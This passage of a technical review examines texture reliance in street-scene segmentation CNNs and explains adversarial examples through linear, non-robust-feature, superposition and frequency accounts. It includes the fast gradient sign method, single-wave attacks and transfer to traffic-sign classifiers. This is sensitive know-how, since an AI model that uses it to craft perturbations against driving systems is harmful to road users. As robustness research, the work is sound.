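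Some of that loss comes from the smoothing itself, which also blurs poles and kerbs. A network trained on mildly smoothed images scored 56.6% on them, so the information removed by smoothing accounts for roughly 16 of the 53 points the ordinary network lost. The other 37 points reflect what the ordinary network had learned to expect, which different training can change. When a fifth of the training images were smoothed to various degrees, a network scored 54.5% on mildly smoothed images and still scored 70.2% on ordinary ones. An ordinary street-scene CNN therefore relies on texture much more than the task requires.

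The network still depended on texture even though it had to trace outlines. In a related test, Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues cropped single objects out of Cityscapes and trained a CNN to classify them. Mild smoothing reduced its accuracy from 91.3% to 56.5%, a smaller proportional loss than in segmentation, though accuracy and IoU are not strictly comparable. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that the CNN didn't have to label every pixel, as a segmentation network does, including those in the middle of the road, far from any edge.

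Texture can be enough for a network to find the road, but it isn't necessary. A network that Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues trained and tested on strongly smoothed images reached an IoU of 90.1% for road, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary network on ordinary images. The IoU fell further for pavement, from 81.9% to 50.3%, and for traffic signs, from 74.3% to 38.3%. The researchers attribute much of this loss to borders that the smoothing erased, so the drop for signs can't be taken as dependence on texture.

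Networks trained by other groups show the same weakness. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) tested 23 pre-trained segmentation networks in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. Four CNNs that scored 75–81% on ordinary Cityscapes images scored only 15–21% on smoothed ones. They scored higher, at 32–38%, when the researchers cut the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture.

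A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a typical cell is about 250 pixels across and can hold a complete sign, pedestrian or distant car. Shuffling the cells disrupts the layout of the street but leaves many objects whole, so the results don't show that street-scene CNNs need texture more than shape.

After smoothing, the same four CNN designs kept 20–27% of their normal score on Cityscapes and 43–46% on ADE20k, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. The networks seem to depend more on texture in street scenes than in more varied ones, even though Mütze and colleagues describe Cityscapes as relatively poor in texture.

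### Simulated surfaces are too informative

In the cue experiment, texture with colour scored 56.5% on CARLA and 20.1% on Cityscapes. CARLA had more training images and fewer classes, which must account for some of the gap. That cannot explain why texture scored higher than shape inside CARLA's regions, since the texture and shape networks had the same number of images. Mütze and colleagues attribute this result to the simulator's small stock of textures. If the same few images of asphalt cover every road, a network can learn those images and will see them again in an unfamiliar test town. Real asphalt varies with age, repairs and weather, and may look much like a concrete wall.

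The evidence is mixed on whether training in a simulator makes a network rely more on texture. Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, compared networks trained on synthetic and real images, testing both on real near-infrared images. Their score runs from 0 for reliance on texture to 1 for reliance on shape. For car interiors, the CNN scored 0.30 after synthetic training and 0.62 after real training, as one would expect. For street scenes, it scored higher after synthetic training (0.43) than after real training (0.37). The synthetic street images were colour frames from a video game, and the researchers found that the textures learned from them did not transfer to near-infrared. That would lower the texture part of the score and make the network trained on synthetic images look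 more shape-based than it is.

Simulated and real streets differ in more than texture. A network trained on CARLA images scored 78.0% in CARLA and 19.5% on Cityscapes. Training on smoothed CARLA images, which made the network nearly insensitive to texture, lowered the Cityscapes score to 10.6%. Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues, who ran these tests, suggest that the simulator's angular objects contribute to the low Cityscapes scores.

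None of these studies repainted an object to fool a network, so we can only infer what they mean for attacks tested solely in simulation. If a CARLA-trained network identifies a road or a car largely by one of a few familiar surfaces, repainting that surface removes an unusually reliable cue, and the attack may look stronger than it would against a network trained on real streets. This doesn't apply to a network trained on photographs and only tested in the simulator, but such a network can perform worse there even without an attack. The Cityscapes network of Heinert, Rottmann and colleagues lost 24 points when they moved it to CARLA, and that weakness may also make an attack look more effective than it is. Running the same attack against two copies of a network, one trained on simulated images and one on photographs, would help show how much the training images affect the result.

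Simulated surfaces could also be more varied. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic collection of German traffic signs, uses a generative network to produce a range of sign textures and defects.

### Signs, vehicles and lanes

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure which cues a traffic-sign classifier uses, and they provide only suggestive evidence. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard CNN with a version whose filters sample more widely spaced pixels, a design that earlier work had found to favour shape. Both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, and only the last layer was trained on the new task. On 953 images of traffic signs, the shape-leaning network scored 85.8% and the standard one 84.7%, a difference of about ten images. On dog breeds, the shape-leaning network scored 45.0% and the standard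 one 71.5%. Classifying signs does not appear to require whatever the standard network uses to tell dog breeds apart. The experiment did not test what a network trained on signs from the start would use.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests individual features of a stop sign. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that a sign detector would accept as stop signs, leaving one feature out of the description each time. The detector accepted 62% of the pictures without the shape, 69% without the colour, 71% without the pattern and 82% without the text. People recognised only 19% of those without text, so they relied on the word "STOP" far more than the detector did. These results rank the features only roughly, because the method optimised every picture to be accepted, and the detector accepted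 54% even with all four features missing.

A classifier can also use what surrounds the sign. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) built six synthetic datasets of 82 sign classes. In three of them, signs appear in their likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning on a country road, and in the other three the background is random. They found that a classifier's use of background can reflect the task and the training data, and does not necessarily mean that it learned poorly. Their method locates the pixels that influence the answer, but it does not separate the effect of texture from that of shape.

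There seems to be no published counterpart to the Cityscapes cue experiments for the object detectors that find vehicles and pedestrians. The segmentation figures are a poor substitute for measurements on detectors or lane networks, because a detector does not have to label every pixel in the middle of a road, and a lane line is so thin that almost all of it is edge.

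## Why can many tiny pixel changes add up to a different answer?

A network that finds the road by its texture will fail if someone replaces that texture. It is less obvious why a network fails when each pixel changes by only one or two brightness levels out of 255 and the asphalt still looks the same. One early explanation is mostly arithmetic, and researchers have since either built on it or tried to explain where its numbers come from.

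### One score, 150,528 small pushes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

A perturbation $\eta$ turns this into

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

so the shift $w \cdot \eta$ is the same for every image. To raise the score as far as a budget of ε allows, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. In symbols, $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and the shift is

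$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, each value contributes only about 0.00004 to the shift in the score. Together they contribute 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a stop sign, a shift of −5.9 lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 5%.

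If the sign of each change is random instead, the contributions are as large as before, but about half of them push the wrong way and most of the effect cancels. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. Here $\sqrt{n}$ is 388, so the typical shift is 388 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. To match the aligned perturbation, random noise would have to change every pixel by 388 brightness levels, which is impossible because a pixel can change by at most 255. This is why a network can work despite ordinary camera noise and still fail under an aligned perturbation of the same strength.

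The weight of 0.01 is an assumption. A classifier that spreads its evidence over more pixels may give each one a smaller weight, so a higher-resolution camera does not necessarily make a network easier to fool. The factor of $\sqrt{n}$ between aligned and random changes holds for weights of any size, as long as they are all similar.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

A CNN behaves like a single weighted sum for small enough changes to its input, because rectification keeps its output linear until some unit crosses zero. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers choose such near-linear parts because they make training easier, and argue that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to perturb.

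For a particular image, the gradient takes the place of $w$. It lists how fast the network's error would grow with a small change to each input value. The attack that follows from this, the fast gradient sign method, is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the network's learned numbers, $x$ is the image and $y$ its correct label. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

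Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under attack. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of all attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These attacks could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph, a change equivalent to one brightness level changed GoogLeNet's label.

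Training a network on digits with random noise as strong as the attack should help if all small changes are equally dangerous. A network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits.

The linear approximation has limits, which Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They computed every point on the straight line between an image and its attacked version where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The line crossed many pieces, whereas under a strictly linear account both ends would lie on the same one. In one test, the pieces were packed 1.36 times as densely as along a random direction in the median case, though in about a quarter of cases they were no denser. The gradient also changed by more than 250% on average along the line.

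Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. It certainly means the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how far the output will move. But an attack can succeed without a constant gradient, as long as enough of the small pixel changes still help once the full perturbation is applied. Stronger attacks avoid much of the problem by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which also keeps the total change within the allowed limit after every step.

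Another result from Sotoudeh and Thakur is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". Networks trained to resist perturbations crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, so they were *more* linear than ordinary ones. The formula for the shift suggests an explanation, since a linear score is easy to move only if its total weight, $\sum|w_i|$, is large. A network's vulnerability therefore probably depends on how steep it is in its worst direction, and linearity mainly makes that direction easy to find.

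### Patterns that help until someone reverses them

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training puts weight on so many faint patterns because they help the network classify images correctly. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor an octagonal outline over a faint surface pattern if both predict the label.

Their definitions make this precise. Let $y$ be +1 for a stop sign and −1 for any other sign. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that for some positive ρ

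$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is *robustly* useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to every image, meaning that for some positive γ

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and "inf" means the worst case over that set. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test.

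Suppose one feature responds to the sign's outline and has an average agreement of 0.7, which no permitted change can lower by more than 0.1. This feature is robust. Another responds to a faint pattern in the paint and has an average agreement of 0.3, which a permitted change can lower to −0.5. This second feature adds a little accuracy on ordinary images, but under attack it becomes evidence for the wrong answer.

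Whether a feature is non-robust depends on which changes are permitted, not on whether it is a texture or a shape. For example, the bold stripes of a pedestrian crossing remain visible when each pixel changes by up to 8/255, so they could be a robust feature under that limit. They would not be robust if the permitted changes included painting over them.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing a person can see predicts the label correctly. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new class and changed the pixels slightly until a standard CNN assigned the picture to that class. They then used the new class as the label, so a picture might be labelled "cat" even though a person would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new network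 from scratch on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
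| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | about 11% |

With random classes, the visible dog doesn't help predict the label, because dogs appear under every label. With fixed classes, every dog is labelled "cat", so a network that learned only from what people can see would label real dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The new network still labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and similar patterns must occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

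The lower score is therefore the better evidence. In the random version, a perturbation may add faint but visible cat-like features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept a calculation by Gabriel Goh that such leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. In the fixed version, visible content lowers the network's score, so leakage is a much weaker objection. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same procedure to medical images, where even a specialist would see the altered pictures as unchanged but mislabelled.

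Ilyas and colleagues also reported that ordinary training on images meant to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust network, but this result has held up less well. In a replication, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that such a network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the specially trained network that had supplied the features. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the images, which suggests that such features are hard to filter out of a dataset.

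Such patterns might mislead a network even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which attack-resistant networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that happen to favor the wrong answer. These images are weak evidence on their own, because any two networks make somewhat different mistakes, but the paper also reports causal evidence for a specific mechanism. If the paper is right, a stretch of patched asphalt could mislead a network by chance.

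### Are they features or bugs?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using either ordinary labels or one of three methods that need no labels: matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

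On CIFAR-10, the worst result for non-robust features was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and have little real content.

This is a fair point about the word "feature", but it gives little reassurance about driving systems. Sign classifiers and road segmenters usually learn from labelled images, which is the setting where the shortcuts work.

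Another objection is that some adversarial examples do not use patterns in the data at all. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but not separately trained copies of it, and a network trained on those examples learned nothing that helped with ordinary photographs. These examples seem to be bugs, meaning accidents of the particular numbers one network learned.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common such bugs are. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and passed each successful example, along with the original image, to four copies of the network trained from different random starting points. They calculated how far the copies' average output moved, relative to the usual distance between images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies also respond to the altered image as if it belonged to a different class, while a value near 0 means the change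 affects only the attacked network.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At the smallest budget, about half of the successful attacks were bugs by this measure, and at the common budget of 8/255 hardly any were. The cut-off of 0.05 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. Still, the "features" and "bugs" explanations both seem to be right, for attacks of different strengths.

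Bugs are also easy to disturb. When Crawford and colleagues applied slight crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to transfer, about 86% reverted to the correct label, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary attack examples. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size and angle change steadily in the camera image, so a bug painted on it would probably not keep working for many frames, though a pattern that uses features of the data would have a better chance.

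### Fragile features can be pieces of meaningful ones

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than signals unrelated to the object. A part like this predicts the class well, but it is so small that a slight change can erase or imitate it.

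They trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and tested them on images built so that only robust features were useful. If the fragile features were unrelated to the robust ones, a network trained on the fixed-class version should score below chance, because everything visible in each training image matched a class other than its label. It scored 22–24% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%, but only 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The ImageNet result is fairly convincing evidence that the two kinds of features are related, while the CIFAR-10 result is marginal.

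If Springer and colleagues are right, fragile features overlap with the local evidence that CNNs relied on heavily in the shape and texture experiments. A corner of a letter or a bit of tyre tread could be both meaningful and fragile. Removing every fragile feature would then remove some of the evidence that makes the network accurate.

### Features that share neurons

More recent work looks for the weakness in how a network stores its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that store more features than they have units. Such a network represents each feature as a direction, which is a particular mixture of units, and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because any one image contains only a few of the features.

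The cost is interference. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Each active feature adds a little to the features it overlaps with, and these contributions sum. Suppose 400 features each overlap by 0.05 with the one for "stop sign". An ordinary street photograph might contain three of them at full strength, which adds 0.15, little enough to ignore. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a real stop sign would. This is the same weighted sum as before, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

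In the toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, though the paper leaves open how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of this vulnerability. They trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition.

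Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real CNN is less direct, because no one can yet turn superposition up or down in a ResNet-18. Instead, they trained a second network to separate its activity into features and counted how many were active. At the last stage, the count was about 126 for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, which fits an attack that nudges many features at once. But the count was only 128 for the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack that still fools networks. Interference at that stage may therefore matter for some attacks and not for others.

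Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small network from the directions of its features. For a change from class $j$ to class $k$, it is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network uses for the two classes. Attacks found by PGD matched this prediction with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the small network is linear and a gradient attack on it could hardly find a very different direction. A better test was to give the network as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing had to overlap. In 1,000 attempts, no attack then succeeded without changing the true class as well.

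On photographs, the result depended on the width of a layer that the researchers placed before the network's final scores. They tested mainly transformers, a different kind of network from convolutional ones, and passed the information for ten classes through this narrow layer. They then compared each attack's effect on the other classes with the effect that the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong regularisation, a common training setting that keeps a network's learned numbers small, also raised the correlation in networks without a narrow layer.

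Stevinson and colleagues claim that interference is sufficient for this kind of weakness, not that it is necessary. An ImageNet ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, so some overlap is unavoidable. A street-scene network with 19 classes has far more room in its last layer, and it is not known whether its earlier layers are crowded enough to matter.

Interference and non-robust features may be parts of one explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features and, with fewer features to store, needs less overlap. In a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. One rival theory, from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), attributes the problem to the number of independent directions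 in which an image can change while the network still assigns it to the same concept.

### Why an attack on one network works on another

All three accounts give a reason why attacks transfer from a substitute network to the target.

According to the linear account, networks trained for the same task resemble the same simple classifier, so changing an image in similar directions causes errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a shallow linear one on images of digits altered to cause errors. When both networks were wrong, the linear one chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear network matched the deep one in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The linear account also fits the universal perturbations described earlier, because a direction that causes an error on one image will often cause errors on others.

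On the non-robust features account, two networks share a weakness if they learned the same fragile patterns from their training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's examples also support this account, since they don't transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

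According to the interference account, whether an attack transfers from one network to another depends on how the networks arrange their features. In toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated and each network arranged its features differently. They transferred 33% of the time when inputs came in pairs, and 98% of the time when correlations among all the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

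The non-robust features account predicts that the data and the task should affect whether attacks transfer between networks more than the architecture does. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, three different CNN designs all trained on labels, but poorly between two ResNets trained in different ways. Architecture still has some effect. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related networks, such as a small and a large EfficientNet. It also finds that attacks built on attack-resistant networks transfer more widely than attacks built on standard ones. Springer and colleagues had already found this and explained it by entanglement, in which an attack on meaningful patterns also disturbs the fragile patterns tied to them.

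None of these experiments used driving networks. If the pattern holds for them, two sign classifiers trained on labelled photographs of the same country's signs should share many weaknesses, even if rival companies designed them. Keeping its architecture secret would then protect a carmaker less than using different training data.

### What is still missing

None of these accounts explains why a damaging pattern should be a texture. The arithmetic only requires the pattern to follow the signs of the weights, whatever they look like. The best perturbation for the classifier that separates 3s from 7s looks unrelated to either digit to people. The definition of a non-robust feature does not mention position or repetition. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations should look like noise because they push many unrelated features at once, but noise differs from a small motif that repeats across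 the frame. However, a CNN applies the same filters at every position, so a motif that works in one place may well work in others. Which motifs work best probably depends on how those filters respond to coarse and fine patterns.

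## Why do the most damaging patterns look like fine, repeating textures?

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A clear sky contains mostly low frequencies, while gravel and narrow stripes contain high ones. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency a digital image can hold.

### Stripes that do not cancel

How strongly a filter responds to each frequency depends on the numbers in it. Take a filter three pixels wide with the values (−1, 2, −1). On a surface of uniform brightness $b$, its response is $-b + 2b - b = 0$, however bright the surface is. Now add faint stripes by raising one pixel by ε, lowering the next by ε, and so on. Centred on a raised pixel, the filter gives

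$$-(-\varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon - (-\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon$$

and on a lowered pixel it gives −4ε. These responses would average out to zero, but rectification replaces every −4ε with 0. The row becomes 4ε, 0, 4ε, 0, with a mean of 2ε, so the stripes leave a trace that later layers can add up over the whole surface.

Wider stripes have less effect on this filter, and so do random changes of the same size:

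| Pattern added to a plain surface | Largest response | Mean after rectification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening by ε | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes four pixels wide | 2ε | 0.5ε |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 2ε | ε |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 4ε | 2ε |
| Random changes of +ε or −ε | 4ε | ε |

This filter is easiest to disturb on smooth areas, such as plain asphalt or the blank background of a sign. Where it already responds strongly, for example along a line of paint, adding or subtracting 4ε leaves the response positive, so rectification changes nothing and the stripes cancel in the average.

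Any stronger response to fine stripes must come from the filter weights learned in training, because convolution alone does not create one. For example, the blurring filter (1, 2, 1) gives exactly 0 for the one-pixel stripes and responds most to uniform brightness.

### One wave for the whole frame

Stripes with soft edges are waves, and waves have a special relationship with convolution. If a filter slides across a wave, the result is a wave of the same frequency, only stronger or weaker and perhaps shifted sideways. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), the amplification is

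$$g(f) = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi f)$$

where $f$ is the number of cycles per pixel. One-pixel stripes have $f = 1/2$ and an amplification of 4, while a wave that repeats every four pixels has an amplification of 2. If five layers in a row use this filter, with nothing between them, the amplifications multiply to 1,024 and 32. A preference that is mild in one layer can become extreme in a deep network.

Any perturbation is a sum of waves, and linear convolution amplifies each wave separately. An attacker with a limited total amount of change therefore does best to put all of it into the single wave that the layers amplify most, with a suitable strength in each colour channel. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved this for a stack of convolutional layers in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, building on the linear account of adversarial examples.

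The proof assumes no rectification, filters that move one pixel at a time, and an image that wraps around, so that its right edge continues at its left. If filters skip positions, the most damaging pattern becomes a combination of a few waves. Real CNNs violate all three assumptions, so the proof is mainly useful for choosing which patterns to test.

Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave to a batch of images, counted how many of the network's labels changed, and repeated this for other frequencies. The attacker chooses two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequency, instead of 150,528 pixel values, and needs only the labels that the network outputs. Tsuzuku and Sato then added the same wave to every image and tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

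| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Best optimised universal pattern, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

On average, the wave changed about 40% of labels at 10/255 and nearly 70% at 20/255. The optimised patterns from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged 54% at 10/255, but they required access to a trained network. Replacing the smooth wave with hard-edged stripes raised the average at 10/255 to about 44%, probably because the stripes change every pixel by the full amount allowed.

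Shared filters seem to be part of the reason. Tsuzuku and Sato ran the same test with smaller images on fully connected networks, in which each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. Most of these networks were not especially sensitive to any particular frequency, while the CNNs usually were, though rarely on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

A wave also looks much the same after a sideways shift, so an attacker doesn't need to align it carefully with a sign or a vehicle, unlike a pattern designed for one part of an object, which may need careful alignment.

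### Why small filters favour fine patterns

The wave result explains why a damaging pattern might repeat, but not why its texture should be fine. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) argues that the small size of the filters is responsible. The argument starts from the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a filter confined to a small region of the image cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies.

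A small filter responds to a broad range of frequencies because it covers too little of the image to distinguish similar ones. Over three pixels, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels looks almost the same as one that repeats every 25. A filter as wide as the image could respond to one slow wave alone, but a small filter that responds to gradual changes in brightness across a surface will usually respond to quicker ones as well, often more strongly.

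The principle allows small filters that don't favour fine patterns, such as the blurring filter (1, 2, 1). Caro and colleagues also proved that smaller filters shift a linear network's weights towards high frequencies, but ordinary CNNs are not linear. The argument therefore depends largely on experiments.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks with filters between 3 and 32 pixels wide on grey images 32 pixels wide. The smaller the filters, the larger the share of high frequencies in the network's overall weights, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. When small filters could take different values at each position, the networks' weights and perturbations contained noticeably less high-frequency energy. The effect therefore depends on the network reusing the same filters across the image, as well as on the filters being small.

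One experiment added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 photograph, in both the training and test sets. The pattern depended only on the photograph's class, so all cats got one pattern and all trucks another. It was confined to low, middle or high frequencies. A network that learned to use the pattern could classify every image correctly, and one that didn't would stay near its normal accuracy.

The table shows the test accuracy (%) of linear networks with three hidden layers. The figures for the fully connected network come from an earlier version of the paper, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020).

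| Network | No signal | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 42.5 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Small filters, not shared | 42.2 | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Full-width shared filters | 40.1 | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 41 | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

Only the network with small shared filters made much use of the high-frequency signal. Depth also mattered, since a version with one hidden layer reached just 53.6%. The fully connected network could have computed the same function as the network with small filters, because both are linear. Its failure shows that the architecture affects which cues a network learns to use during training, as well as which ones it can use.

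Comparisons between the columns are less informative because Caro and colleagues made the high-frequency signal 1,000 times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match the natural strength of each band. The networks are also very simple, with accuracies of around 41% on ordinary images. In a related experiment, the researchers scattered the signal across frequencies and also tested networks with rectification. Small shared filters again did best, at about 98%, but full-width filters reached 80–87%, well above the fully connected network's 55–60%.

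Small filters do not create the weakness itself. In the earlier version, Caro and colleagues attacked 18 networks, including several without ordinary convolutional layers, and fooled each of them on at least 99.7% of images. The frequency content of the perturbations changed with the architecture. On this evidence, coarser patterns, not fewer patterns, would fool a network with larger filters.

### Fine detail that helps the network

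Training pushes a network to use high frequencies only if they help predict the label. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that they can. They split CIFAR-10 photographs into a low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original, and a high-frequency part, in which people can make out hardly anything. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly.

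Eight chosen examples are little evidence of how common this is. Yin, Lopes and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), training and testing networks on ImageNet photographs with most of the low frequencies removed. The images looked nearly blank, but a network still classified more than 50% of them correctly, compared with 76% for ordinary photographs. With the opposite filter, which reduced each photograph to blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

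Wang and colleagues got a much weaker result when they trained on high frequencies and tested on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 20% when they removed only the very lowest frequencies from the training images, and close to the 10% expected from guessing when they removed more. Training on low frequencies alone gave 62–77%. The two studies are compatible. Fine detail carries information about the label, but a network trained only on fine detail performs poorly when the much stronger coarse patterns return.

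An ordinary network learns from both coarse and fine waves, and some networks come to depend heavily on the fine ones. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) filtered CIFAR-10 test images to keep only the coarsest waves, those with up to five cycles across the picture. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 94.9% to 18.6%. A ResNet-50 trained with a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies scored 87.1% on ordinary images and 78.3% on the filtered ones. The coarse waves therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, as they did for the street-scene networks that relied on texture more than they had to.

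These invisible but useful details fit the definition of a non-robust feature, and Yin and colleagues suggest they are related to the features Ilyas and colleagues found. Natural images have little energy at high frequencies, so an attacker can overwrite their high-frequency content with a small change.

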